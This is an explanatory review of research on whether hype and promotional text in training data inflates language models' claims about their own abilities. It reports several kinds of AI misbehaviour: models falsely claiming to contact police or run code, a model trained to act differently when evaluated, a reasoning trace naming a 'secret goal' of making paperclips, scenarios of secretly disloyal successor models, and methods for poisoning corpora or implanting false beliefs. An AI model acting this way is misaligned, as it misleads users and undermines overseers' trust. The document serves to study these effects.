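# How promotional and hype text in training corpora shapes models' claims about their own abilities

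## What a capability claim is and why training text might inflate it

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, make statements about themselves. They tell users that they can solve a problem or that they have just run a program, and answering a question implies that they know the answer. Some of these statements are false. In *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, Lee (2026) cast eight models as the assistant at a water park and had them respond to a violent quarrel between guests. Most replied with lines such as "I'll notify the police", although they had no way to contact anyone outside the conversation.

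A capability claim is any explicit or implied statement by a model about its abilities, tools, past actions or knowledge. Models learn to write from text, much of it from the web, which includes advertising for AI and posts by people who are excited about it. Models may therefore overstate their abilities because some of what they learned about AI came from people who were selling it. This is plausible, but the water-park reply has more than one possible explanation. Advertising may have taught the models that AI assistants summon help, or, as Lee suspects, the models may have inferred from the job title that they had the powers of a real park assistant.

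### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer trains a neural network on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens (word-sized pieces of text) to predict each token from the ones before it. The resulting base model does not reliably answer its user. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, a study of where models' statements about themselves come from, Šekrst (2026) points out that a base model may follow a question with another question, because questions often come in runs in its training data. By the same logic, it will continue a press release in the style of a press release.

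Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer first continues the next-token training on example dialogues in which a user asks something and an assistant answers well. Then people, or models used in their place, compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred answers. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. Šekrst gives the example of 0.6 billion tokens of dialogue against 4 trillion of pretraining text, or about one token in 6,700. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the result as a character, the assistant persona, whose lines the model writes when it answers a user. On this account, pretraining gives the model many possible characters, and post-training selects one and refines it.

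Whoever deploys a trained model can give it more information through a system prompt, a block of text that the model receives before the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's apps use one at the start of every conversation, partly to supply current facts such as which models and products the company offers. The prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), an Indonesian-language page that gives the prompt in English, opens with the model's version and a description of the app's voice mode. A Claude model that mentions voice mode to a user may therefore be repeating its system prompt rather than an advertisement from its training data.

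### Ability, tools and knowledge

Capability claims come in three kinds, and a test that catches one kind can easily miss another.

A claim about ability ("I can solve this") is a forecast. To check it, an evaluator needs to collect the forecast and the attempt separately, over many tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked each model for its probability of success on 1,140 Python programming tasks and then, in a separate prompt, for the program. They turned off the hidden reasoning that newer models carry out before answering, because a model that reasons first may solve the task before predicting that it will succeed.

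A claim about tools or actions, such as "I ran the code", should be checked against the record of what tools the system had and what it did. The quality of the answer doesn't show whether the claim is true, because a model can state the correct output of a program it never ran, and a test that scores only the output will mark it correct. Some claims are clearly false even without the record. For example, Marks and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes described running code on its own MacBook Pro.

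Models' claims about what they know are mostly implicit. A model that confidently names an obscure chemist's birthplace implies that it knows the birthplace. If it was guessing, that implication is false even when the guess is right. To test such claims, an evaluator needs questions with known answers and must count wrong answers separately from abstentions, such as "I don't know". In 2025, OpenAI tested o3 on questions about publicly known facts about people. o3 made more claims overall than the earlier o1, so it got more right and also more wrong. Counting only the correct answers would have missed the increase in errors.

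An overclaim is a capability claim that exceeds what the model can do, has, did or knows in that setting. Lee argues that evaluators should judge a claim against the powers available in the deployment they are testing, regardless of what the same model could do elsewhere. "I'll alert the staff" is a fair statement from an assistant with a link to the park's radio, but an overclaim from the same model without one. Lee accepts that some of these replies plausibly copy real systems whose software is allowed to contact staff, but they are still overclaims when the model giving them can't do so.

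An underclaim is the opposite error, in which a model denies having an ability, tool or piece of knowledge that it has. The system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, which the software developer Simon Willison has examined, instructs the model to search for a suitable tool before saying it lacks access to, for example, a user's calendar or past conversations. Anthropic presumably wrote this rule because it had seen enough underclaims to need one. Any study of overclaiming has to count underclaims too, because a model that denied every ability would never overclaim but would be useless.

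### Measuring overconfidence

When a model can attach a probability to its claim, we can measure its calibration gap, which is the average stated probability of success minus the actual success rate. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, predicts an 80% chance of success on average, and passes 55. The gap is 80 − 55 = 25 percentage points. A positive gap means the model is overconfident, and a negative gap means it is underconfident.

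Discrimination is how well the model's stated probabilities of success separate the tasks it will pass from the tasks it will fail. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model gave a higher figure to a randomly chosen task it passed than to a randomly chosen task it failed, with a tie counting as half. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1.

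The AUROC depends only on the order of the stated probabilities, and the calibration gap only on their average and the pass rate, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Take three imaginary models that each pass the same 55 tasks out of 100:

| Stated probabilities | Average | Calibration gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 80% | 25 points | 0.5 |
| 89% on the 55 it passes, 69% on the 45 it fails | 80% | 25 points | 1.0 |
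| 55% on every task | 55% | 0 points | 0.5 |

The model that answers 89% or 69% sorts its tasks perfectly, so a user who learned to read its "69%" as a no could rely on it completely. It is still exactly as overconfident as the model that answers 80% every time. The model with no gap doesn't help users decide which tasks to hand over.

Real models tend to overestimate their success but have modest skill at discrimination. Every model that Barkan and colleagues tested overestimated its success rate on the programming tasks, yet most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would pass. Psychologists draw the same distinction under other names. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models monitor their own performance, calls discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity" and the match between confidence and success "metacognitive calibration".

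The calibration gap is a more natural measure than AUROC for testing a hypothesis about hype. General praise of AI could raise a model's estimate on every task without teaching it which tasks are hard, which would widen the gap and leave the AUROC roughly unchanged. But the gap is an average, so overconfidence on some tasks can cancel underconfidence on others. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found the greatest overconfidence on difficult tests and substantial underconfidence on easy ones. A model that states 80% confidence on 100 easy tasks and passes 95, then states 60% on 100 hard tasks and passes 45, has an overall gap of zero, although it is off by 15 percentage points on both sets. The study's pattern also counts a little against the simplest version of the hype hypothesis, because a uniform push towards confidence would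 not by itself explain underconfidence on easy tasks.

### The hypothesis in four links

Promotional text is written to sell or advertise something, and includes product pages, press releases and launch posts. Enthusiast text is unpaid writing in forums, newsletters and tutorials that praises or exaggerates what AI can do. Zhang, Blodgett and Markl (2026), in *A natural language interface for everyday life*, collected promotional text from the websites of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. OpenAI advertised GPT-5 as a model that "puts expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands". Google's page for Gemini 3 offered "Learn anything", "Build anything" and "Plan anything". Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, traced chatbot hype beyond company websites to the blogs and interviews of prominent technology figures and articles in the *New York Times*, and found that part of the hype was presenting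 language models as if they were models of knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether the slogans are true, but even accurate advertising can lead a model to overclaim. Google illustrated "Plan anything" with a user typing "organize my inbox". A version of Gemini with access to someone's mail may do that well, but the same model cannot do it in a chat window without that access. If it learned from such pages that it organises inboxes, but not that it needs access to the mail, it could claim the ability where it doesn't have it. Slogans tend to leave out such conditions, and Zhang and colleagues observe that the marketing lists set very different activities side by side without explaining what doing them well would involve.

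Spelled out, the suspicion that such text inflates models' claims is a chain of four links:

1. Promotional text about AI enters the training corpus.
2. The model learns the picture of AI that this text contains.
3. The model applies that picture to itself.
4. The effect survives post-training.

If any link fails, this explanation is wrong, even if models still overclaim for other reasons. Enthusiast text could affect models' claims in the same way. So could sceptical articles and descriptions of older, weaker systems, but these would push a model towards underclaiming. Researchers have studied the links separately, using different models and looking at different outcomes, and no known experiment has varied the promotional text in training and counted the resulting capability claims.

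The best understood step is how promotional text enters the corpus. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated that some of the comments people leave on others' web pages survive crawling and filtering, whereas automatically placed advertisements do not reach the extracted text. The promotional text that could matter is therefore the ordinary prose of web pages, and banner advertisements are probably irrelevant.

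Decent evidence also suggests that models absorb descriptions of the world they operate in. In *Social Priors* (2026), further training on documents about the intentions of people who use AI assistants shifted what models stated about those people, even when the documents made up only 1% of the training tokens. Those statements were about users, though, so the result doesn't directly show that training text changes what models claim about themselves.

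In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, including whether they would give in to a user's pushback. Even when the models saw the exact test items, their predictions correlated only weakly with what they then did (0.24). Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour just as well (0.28). Models seem to describe themselves largely by applying a general theory of AI assistants, with a favourable bias added. They could have learned such a theory from text about AI or from the dialogues in post-training, and this result doesn't show which.

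Whether anything survives post-training is the most uncertain of the four. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on differing amounts of text about AI behaviour, then made them choose between a well-behaved and a misbehaving course of action. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%, and a large advantage remained after post-training. Extra documents about misbehaving AI raised the share to 51%, but after post-training those models chose badly less often than models trained without the extra documents. The effect of pretraining text can therefore persist or reverse, and nobody knows which would happen with text that inflates AI's abilities.

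Šekrst's findings raise the further possibility that pretraining text has little to do with models' inflated capability claims. In the small open models Šekrst traced, the stock phrases assistants use to deny being conscious were almost absent from the pretraining corpora but common in the curated dialogues used in post-training. Capability claims may have a different origin, since web pages about what AI can do are presumably far more common than web pages in which an AI denies having feelings. But if capability claims also come mainly from post-training, a model would make much the same claims even if its developer removed every product page from the pretraining corpus.

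## How much promotional text about AI reaches a model

How much promotional text reaches a model is the easiest step to check, because some developers publish their training data and the programs that produced it. Useful test cases include a banner advertisement for a chatbot, a company's product page, a press release that fifty websites have copied, and an enthusiast's tutorial on what the chatbot can do. Whether a model trains on them depends on a series of fairly crude filters, none of which checks whether a page is true.

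Developers used to choose more of their sources by hand. Early collections such as the Pile and RedPajama combined sources like Wikipedia, Reddit and books, while the more recent FineWeb and DCLM come entirely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025, *Organize the Web*). Few people choosing sources by hand would include product pages, but a web crawl collects them by default.

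Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, took about three quarters of its pretraining tokens from Common Crawl. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 252.6 billion documents crawled between 2013 and the end of 2024. Their paper, *Olmo 3*, reports how many documents most of the processing steps removed.

### From web page to plain text

Most banner advertisements never enter Common Crawl, because it saves a page's code as the server sends it, without running the scripts inside. The saved page has only an empty slot, which a script auctions to advertisers when someone opens the page in a browser. Graf and colleagues examined 1,056,481 advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, 0.15% were image banners without readable text, and they could not classify the remaining 7%.

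A crawler that runs the scripts would collect hardly any more ad text. When Graf and colleagues reopened 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser, most ad slots filled up, but 76% of them held frames whose contents the browser hides from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained text, but all of it was either Google's suggestions of topics to explore or stray program code.

The count left out sponsored articles, affiliate links and banners that a site's owner places directly. A crawler would save a sponsored article like any other because it is part of the page's text, so promotion enters a corpus mainly as page content.

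Next, a program strips out the page's code and keeps the text. The press release and the tutorial should come through nearly whole, but the product page may not. Much of the marketing that Zhang and colleagues collected was animated. OpenAI's introductory video for GPT-5 flashes the model's strengths across the screen, and a sentence on Anthropic's site about what people use Claude for changes its ending every few seconds. Words inside a video never reach the extraction program, and words that a script inserts are missing from the saved copy, so some of the showiest advertising for AI probably never reaches a model. According to *WCXB* (2026), a benchmark for extraction programs, pages that show products as a grid of cards put the descriptions in brief overlays or blocks of structured data, which an extractor looking for ordinary prose can miss.

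### Rules and duplicates

Ettinger and colleagues then applied rule-based filters, which removed about 85% of the documents:

| Filter | Share of the original documents removed |
|---|---|
| Blocklist of web addresses (spam and adult sites) | 0.9% |
| Very short or very long documents | 40.4% |
| Too many symbols or too few letters | 22.1% |
| Heavy repetition within the document | 12.5% |
| Little left after deleting lines such as "items in cart" | 2.8% |
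| Not in English | 2.4% |
| Fewer than five sentences, or many suspicious ones | 3.7% |

None of these rules targets advertising, and Ettinger and colleagues did not report removal rates by kind of page, but we can infer fairly well how the rules would affect the three remaining examples. A landing page made of slogans and buttons could fail for being too short or too repetitive. Slogans also often have many capitalised words, which is one sign of a suspicious sentence under the rules. A press release is a few hundred words of ordinary prose and should pass easily. So should the tutorial, unless it is mostly code.

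Deduplication is the step most likely to remove copies of the press release. Ettinger and colleagues first removed exact copies, which made up 67% of the documents still in the pool, partly because crawlers save the same sites repeatedly. Many of the fifty copies would survive this pass, since each site adds its own headings and links, and a single different word prevents an exact match. They then searched for near-copies, with a target of 80% overlap between the documents' short word sequences, and kept the most recently crawled version.

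But this second pass ran separately on 32 parts of the corpus, so it never compared near-copies in different parts. If fifty near-copies reached this stage and were split among the parts at random, they would land in about 25 parts, and about 25 copies would survive. A third pass deleted repeated passages of 500 bytes or more (very roughly 80 words), but it also ran separately on more than 50 parts. This estimate is calculated from the design, not measured, but it suggests that a widely copied press release can still appear in the corpus a dozen times or more.

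Deduplication also compares only wording, so it removes copied text much more easily than repeated claims. If ten bloggers each restate the claims of a launch post in their own words, all ten posts can stay in the corpus.

### Whether quality filters favour company prose

In the last step, Ettinger and colleagues scored documents for quality, using a small classifier trained to tell good examples from ordinary web text. The good examples came from three collections of chatbot-style dialogue and from ELI5, a set of plain-language answers to questions on Reddit. Within each of 24 topics, they discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of documents and repeated the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. They also raised the share of science and software topics, which presumably include much of the writing about AI. Because they sorted pages by topic and not by format, this increase applied to both textbook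 chapters and product pages that scored well.

The best evidence suggests that such a classifier marks down polished company prose, even though that prose is at least grammatical and well organised. Wettig and colleagues took a 200-billion-token corpus that had already been deduplicated and filtered by rules, and used a small model to sort its pages into 24 formats. They then separately applied two widely used quality filters, each time keeping roughly the top 15% of the text. The FineWeb-Edu filter scores a page's educational value. The DCLM filter scores its resemblance to a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations, so it is the more similar of the two to Olmo 3's classifier.

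| Format | Before quality filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Organisations' news and press releases | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Organisations' "about" pages | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Spam and short advertisements | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% |

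The first four formats, where most promotional text would fall, together shrank from 18.8% of the corpus to 8.6% under one filter and 5.1% under the other. Tutorials grew under both filters, and blogs, comments and tutorials together grew from 34.8% to 43.5% under the DCLM filter. So of the four examples, the enthusiast's tutorial is the most likely to survive filtering, and enthusiast text may well reach models in larger amounts than companies' own advertising. Olmo 3 discarded only the bottom 40%, so its filter probably affected each format less.

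These labels are rough. The product-page label includes university course descriptions, and the press-release label includes announcements by charities and government agencies. The shares also reveal little about which product pages survive. When Wettig and colleagues copied the DCLM filter's mix of topics and formats but picked pages at random within each, they recovered only 35% of its benefit to model performance, so most of the benefit comes from how the filter chooses among pages of the same kind. It could cut product pages heavily and still keep the most polished ones. *propella-1* (2026), which labelled over three billion pretraining documents for several properties, likewise found that documents with similar quality scores can differ greatly in other ways.

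A lot of enthusiasm about AI ends up in user comments, and one estimate follows such comments from the crawl through to the final filter. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. They replaced those comments with short texts they had written and ran the pages through tools from the Olmo 3 pipeline. Extraction kept 72% of the inserted texts. Of the pages that remained, 29% passed the rule-based filters, 40% of those passed the language filters and 47% of those passed the quality filter, so about 5.5% passed all three stages. Multiplying 3.4%, 72% and 5.5% gives 0.13% of all crawled pages. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus. The pipeline discards most crawled pages, so pages with comments must make up more than 0.13% of what is left.

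Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this on claims that one brand is better than another, such as Boeing over Airbus, by asking a model to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. The claim remained in 65% of 300 documents. If the same holds for AI advertising, rewriting would often keep the promotional claim but remove the sales language that identified it as promotion.

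### How much of it concerns AI

The shares that Wettig and colleagues measured cover every subject, not just AI. The nearest figure for AI comes from Tice and colleagues, who built a blocklist to remove discussion of AI from the corpus for their pretraining experiment. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of a 500-billion-token corpus, or about 46.5 billion tokens, and 7.88% of the smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of pretraining.

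The 9.30% share removed by the blocklist is surprisingly large, but it doesn't measure hype. The blocklist covered general discussion of AI and unfriendly portrayals of non-human intelligences, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It removed whole documents, so a long page counts in full even if only part of it is about AI. The figure also counts product pages, lectures, news reports and novels together.

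The two studies together give a rough guess if we assume that pages about AI come in the same mix of formats as other pages. Company pages and spam made up 18.8% of the text before quality filtering and 5.1% after the DCLM filter, so those about AI would make up between 0.5% and 1.7% of the corpus. Blogs, comments and tutorials about AI, including those that complain about it, would make up 3% to 4%. The real figures could easily lie outside these ranges. Companies market AI heavily, so its share of product pages and press releases may be well above average.

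Even the low estimate, half a percent of 500 billion tokens, comes to 2.5 billion tokens of promotional text, about four times as much as all the dialogue in Šekrst's example of post-training. Enough promotional text remains after filtering to matter, though its volume alone doesn't show how much influence it has.

### What writing about AI says

Zhang and colleagues studied marketing for models released in 2024 and 2025, and found that it rarely defines abilities precisely. Anthropic promises on its site that "if you can dream it, Claude can do it". The marketing uses "plan" for an evening out, a month of meals and a company's social media calendar, as if these were one skill. Words for thinking appear throughout. Google calls Gemini a "partner in complex reasoning", and Meta calls one version of Llama among the smartest language models in the world.

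The companies support their claims with benchmark scores and sample prompts, often with the model's answer. Sample prompts appeared on almost every page in the collection. They may affect a model that learns from this text more than the slogans do, because they resemble the situation the model will face, in which a user asks for something and an AI responds. In advertising, the AI nearly always succeeds, since a company has little reason to show its model saying that it lacks the right tool or doesn't know. However, Zhang and colleagues interpreted the marketing and did not count how often each kind of claim occurs, so we can't use their study to estimate how much of a corpus looks like this.

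Researchers, as well as marketers, overstate what AI can do. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) defines AI hype as claims about a system's performance or abilities that lack proper empirical or theoretical support, and traces much of it to researchers. One example is describing a high score on a multiple-choice test as language understanding. Another is the AlphaZero paper, which called DeepMind's game-playing system "superhuman" and said it worked without human knowledge, although people who understood the game had built it. Thais also blames funding that rewards exaggeration and journalists who struggle to check what researchers tell them.

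Filters that cut product pages favour academic prose, so an inflated claim about AI is more likely to reach a model from a research paper than from a product page. In the corpus that Wettig and colleagues studied, academic writing's share rose from 2.7% to 9.7% under the FineWeb-Edu filter and to 4.9% under the DCLM filter. Olmo 3 also drew 13.6% of its pretraining tokens from a separate collection of academic PDFs. Most of those papers are not about AI, and most papers on AI are presumably more careful than an advertisement.

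The same corpora also contain a great deal of writing with the opposite message. Zhang and colleagues describe a substantial body of work in which scholars, journalists and commentators argue that AI products are much less capable than their makers say. Some of them call the industry a "con" or "snake oil". Thais, for example, judged large language models to be largely untrustworthy and "perhaps of limited practical utility". That judgment was about the models of 2022 and 2023, and a current model that applied it to itself would badly understate its abilities.

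Advertising also goes out of date. An advertisement that exaggerated what a chatbot could do in 2023 may understate what a model trained on it in 2026 can do. The crawls behind Olmo 3 start in 2013, more than nine years before ChatGPT appeared, and end in December 2024, before GPT-5 launched. Deduplication removes an old page only if a newer one is nearly identical, so the corpus keeps descriptions of several generations of weaker systems.

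## How descriptions of AI become a model's behaviour

Most promotional text describes what an AI does without showing the AI at work. A launch post may describe a chatbot as writing excellent code without including any code. For such a post to change a model's claims, the model has to use the description it learned in training when it replies, even though nothing in the user's message refers to the post. Researchers call this out-of-context learning, in contrast to in-context learning, where a model learns a behaviour from instructions or examples in the prompt.

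### The Pangolin experiment

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested out-of-context learning with seven invented chatbots. One of them, Pangolin, answered every question in German. The researchers trained several base models on descriptions of the chatbots, but not on examples of their answers. The largest model was a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The researchers then asked each model how Pangolin would reply to an ordinary question in English. The prompt didn't mention German, so a reply in German had to come from what the model had learned from the descriptions.

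The researchers first trained GPT-3 on 300 identical copies of each description, with little effect. The model behaved as described in at most 6% of cases across the seven chatbots, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the grading. When they replaced the copies with 300 rewordings, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", the score rose to 17%. Adding sample answers from three other chatbots raised it further, but sample answers without rewordings had no effect. Larger models did better than smaller ones.

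Deduplication may not be enough to remove the effect of hype, because it leaves reworded copies in place, and repetition of that kind had an effect here.

Even the smallest models learned to recall what Pangolin does when asked, but they were much worse at doing it themselves. Models also struggled when they had to combine two documents. When one document described Pangolin as the German-speaking chatbot, another said the company Latent made it, and the prompt mentioned only "Latent's AI assistant", the best model scored 9%.

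A model may also learn a fact about itself without connecting it to itself. Berglund and colleagues compare this to Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs daily medication. He won't look for the medication until he realises that he may be Brad Pitt. Likewise, a model trained on many descriptions of AI assistants has to treat itself as one before those descriptions affect its claims about itself.

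### Documents about a real model

Pangolin was fictional, and GPT-3 is very weak by current standards. In a more realistic version, which Marks and colleagues describe, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained Llama Nemotron, a real assistant, on documents about itself. According to the documents, Llama Nemotron adds type hints to its Python code only when someone is evaluating it. (Type hints are optional labels for the kind of data a function takes and returns.) The trained model then added type hints when the prompt mentioned an evaluation, or when it could infer that one was under way.

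This method, called synthetic document fine-tuning, further trains a model on generated documents that present a chosen claim as true. The documents are easy to make. For a later experiment with the same type-hints claim, *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) used a short prompt to request documents from two commercial models. The documents were to be three to five paragraphs long and varied in style, with no disclaimers and no mention that the text was synthetic.

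A product page has much in common with these documents, since it names a model and describes what it does. But developers collect most pretraining text before they announce the model they are training, so the corpus will contain hardly any advertising for that model, though it will contain advertising for its predecessors and competitors. To overclaim because of those pages, the model has to go from "that assistant can do this" to "I can do this", which is a little like the two-document version of the Pangolin test.

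### Why a description would change behaviour

The persona selection model is the theory that an assistant's replies are lines written for a character. It offers an explanation for why a system trained to predict text would act on what it has read about chatbots. If the system is predicting what the assistant character would write, anything it learns about that character should change its predictions. A dialogue in which the assistant boasts is evidence that the assistant is boastful, and so is an article reporting that it boasts.

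Marks and colleagues compare this to Bayesian updating, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Suppose a model gives equal weight to a careful assistant and a boastful one, and then trains on a reply that the boastful one would be three times as likely to write. If training strictly followed this rule, the odds would become three to one in favour of the boastful assistant, and unrelated replies would become more boastful too. Marks and colleagues think the strict version is probably too strong, but something like it does seem to happen. For example, models trained to write insecure code have later expressed a desire to harm people. This no longer happened when the prompts in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because writing bad code on request is weak evidence about a person's character.

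Text about AI can also surface in a finished assistant. In one experiment, researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model completed it with "making paperclips". An AI that turns everything into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk, and it is very hard to see how anything in Claude's post-training could have rewarded that goal. If a model can pick up a goal from such writing, it could presumably also pick up claims about its abilities from product pages.

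But the same theory can also explain overclaiming without hype, because most characters in the training data are human. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. No company advertises that ability, so the claim more likely came from ordinary text about human shopkeepers.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains. At one extreme, the trained network only simulates the assistant, and all goals belong to that character. At the other, the network has its own goals and only plays the assistant. They also describe an intermediate case, in which post-training builds a simple mechanism for switching between characters. If a developer rewarded user engagement, the model might then switch to whichever character keeps the user talking, even if none of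 the characters has that goal.

Marks and colleagues see weaknesses in their evidence too. Studies of networks' internal workings have found that the assistant persona reuses patterns learned in pretraining, but reused patterns may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones. It is also unclear how much post-training can teach from scratch. Models have struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but small models trained on hard chess puzzles seem to have gained a new ability. The team expects much larger post-training runs could make finished models less like their base models.

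The theory is also rather hard to refute. When an assistant behaves like a person, Marks and colleagues count that as evidence for the theory, and when it makes a bizarre mistake, they mostly attribute the mistake to the network failing to play the character. They may well be right, but because the theory can account for both kinds of behaviour, its ability to explain known cases is weak support. Experiments that change the training text about AI and measure the result are more informative.

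### Pretraining on good and bad examples of AI

Tice and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment of this kind. They changed the pretraining data itself and then followed the models through post-training, whereas Hua and colleagues further trained a finished assistant. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality documents in a stage known as midtraining. Each model cost roughly $35,000 to train.

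They compared four versions of the data:

- In the unfiltered version, they left the web text as it was.
- In the filtered version, their blocklist removed most discussion of AI, and other web text took its place.
- In the misalignment version, they added documents about AIs that behave badly to the unfiltered text.
- In the alignment version, they added documents about AIs that behave well.

The added documents made up about 1% of the tokens in both pretraining and midtraining. Language models wrote them in formats such as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction.

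The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 scenarios from articles and similar sources. For each of these, Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation makes the good choice, and about as many in which it makes the bad choice. The other 1,503 scenarios came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they show whether the effect spreads beyond the situations described in training.

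The table gives the share of bad choices. The last column is for post-trained models without a system prompt.

| Training text | Base model, article scenarios | Base model, textbook scenarios | After post-training, article scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misalignment documents added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Alignment documents added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

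For the base models, the results mostly fit the idea that a model behaves like the AIs described in its training text. Removing text about AI reduced bad choices, and adding text about well-behaved AIs almost eliminated them, even in the textbook scenarios. The misalignment documents had a much weaker effect, and none in the textbook scenarios.

Post-training then used about 4 billion tokens of example dialogues, followed by about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The alignment model's rate of bad choices rose from 9% to 13%. Tice and colleagues attribute the rise to a mismatch, since the safety examples in post-training mostly covered users misusing the model rather than a model deceiving its developers.

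The misalignment model is an exception, because it ended up with a lower rate of bad choices than the unfiltered model. With a system prompt for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the rates were 21% and 34%, a wider gap than in the table. One possible explanation is that a model trained on many examples of a bad behaviour represents it more distinctly, which makes it easier to target in post-training. But part of the fall came before post-training. The rate dropped sharply at the start of midtraining, although the proportion of misalignment documents had not changed, and Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

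Timing also mattered. In other runs, the researchers added the misalignment documents only during midtraining or only in a final billion tokens after it, and used about a tenth as many documents. The base models then made bad choices 67% and 74% of the time, respectively. After post-training, the rate was still about 45%, well above that of the unfiltered model. So text about misbehaving AI made the finished assistant worse when it was added late, although it had improved the assistant when spread throughout training. Hype from a web crawl is spread throughout pretraining. If it behaved like the misalignment documents, post-training might more than undo its effect, though this reversal may be specific to text about misbehaviour.

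Tice and colleagues also tested the post-trained models with the system prompt "You are an AI assistant," and the results support the idea that models apply what they have learned about AI to themselves. In the article scenarios, the prompt raised the unfiltered model's rate of bad choices from 35% to 41%, while the filtered model stayed at 31%. In the textbook scenarios, the unfiltered model's rate rose from 29% to 39%, and the filtered model's by only one percentage point. Telling a model that it is an AI seems to matter more when its training data contains a lot about AIs. However, the prompt made no difference to the model with misalignment documents spread throughout its training, which doesn't fit this pattern.

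The experiment used small models and had them choose between two written options, which is very different from acting. Tice and colleagues did only one training run per condition, so their error bars reflect variation between prompts, not between training runs. The 36-point effect of the alignment documents is large enough that this doesn't matter, but the 6-point effect of the misalignment documents might not reappear in a second run.

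Models improved much less when Tice and colleagues used stories with admirable AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, than when they used short, direct accounts of what an AI does in a given situation. The stories had little to do with the test scenarios, and many of their tokens described plot and scenery. The comparison was also uneven, because thousands of the short accounts had been written for the test. Product pages are closer to those accounts than to novels. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) has since tried a more direct method, adding first-person reflections to about a tenth of the pretraining documents.

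### Whether models discount unreliable sources

People discount an advertisement because they know who is paying for it. If models also discounted promotional text, hype might do little harm, however much of it was in their training data.

Some evidence suggests that models can learn which sources to trust. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) proposed the idea in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, and Berglund and colleagues tested a version of it by training GPT-3 on two conflicting descriptions of each of 60 invented chatbots, one credited to "TechNews" and the other to "BusinessNews". For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained unlabelled descriptions that agreed with one source or the other. When these agreed with TechNews for 75% of the 40, the model gave TechNews's version for 92% of the remaining 20.

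That experiment made the task easy for the model. Every description began with the name of its source, the data contained plenty of evidence about which source was more reliable, and the model only had to recall a description. When the researchers required it to act on the more reliable source's description, their early results were inconclusive.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply fine-tuning on synthetic documents can implant a false fact. This is closer to the ordinary case, in which a claim appears in many documents. For each fact, they wrote a detailed account of a world in which it is true. A language model then proposed types of document, came up with ideas for each type, and wrote and revised the documents. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been trained as an assistant, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000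 ordinary web pages.

One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The trained model repeated this and also used the wrong temperature when writing software for a smart oven. The false fact even affected its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. For most of the facts, the model also held its position when told that it had been trained on something false, and when a second model argued against it over several turns. It believed the facts in the sense that it behaved as if they were true.

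To test the effect of credibility, Slocum and colleagues made four altered versions of the documents. Three credited the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody, and the fourth replaced technical language with everyday words. Changing the attribution did not affect how strongly the model believed the claims. Everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but those rewrites also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Stating the claim directly and keeping the documents consistent with one another helped most, while making them look realistic mattered much less.

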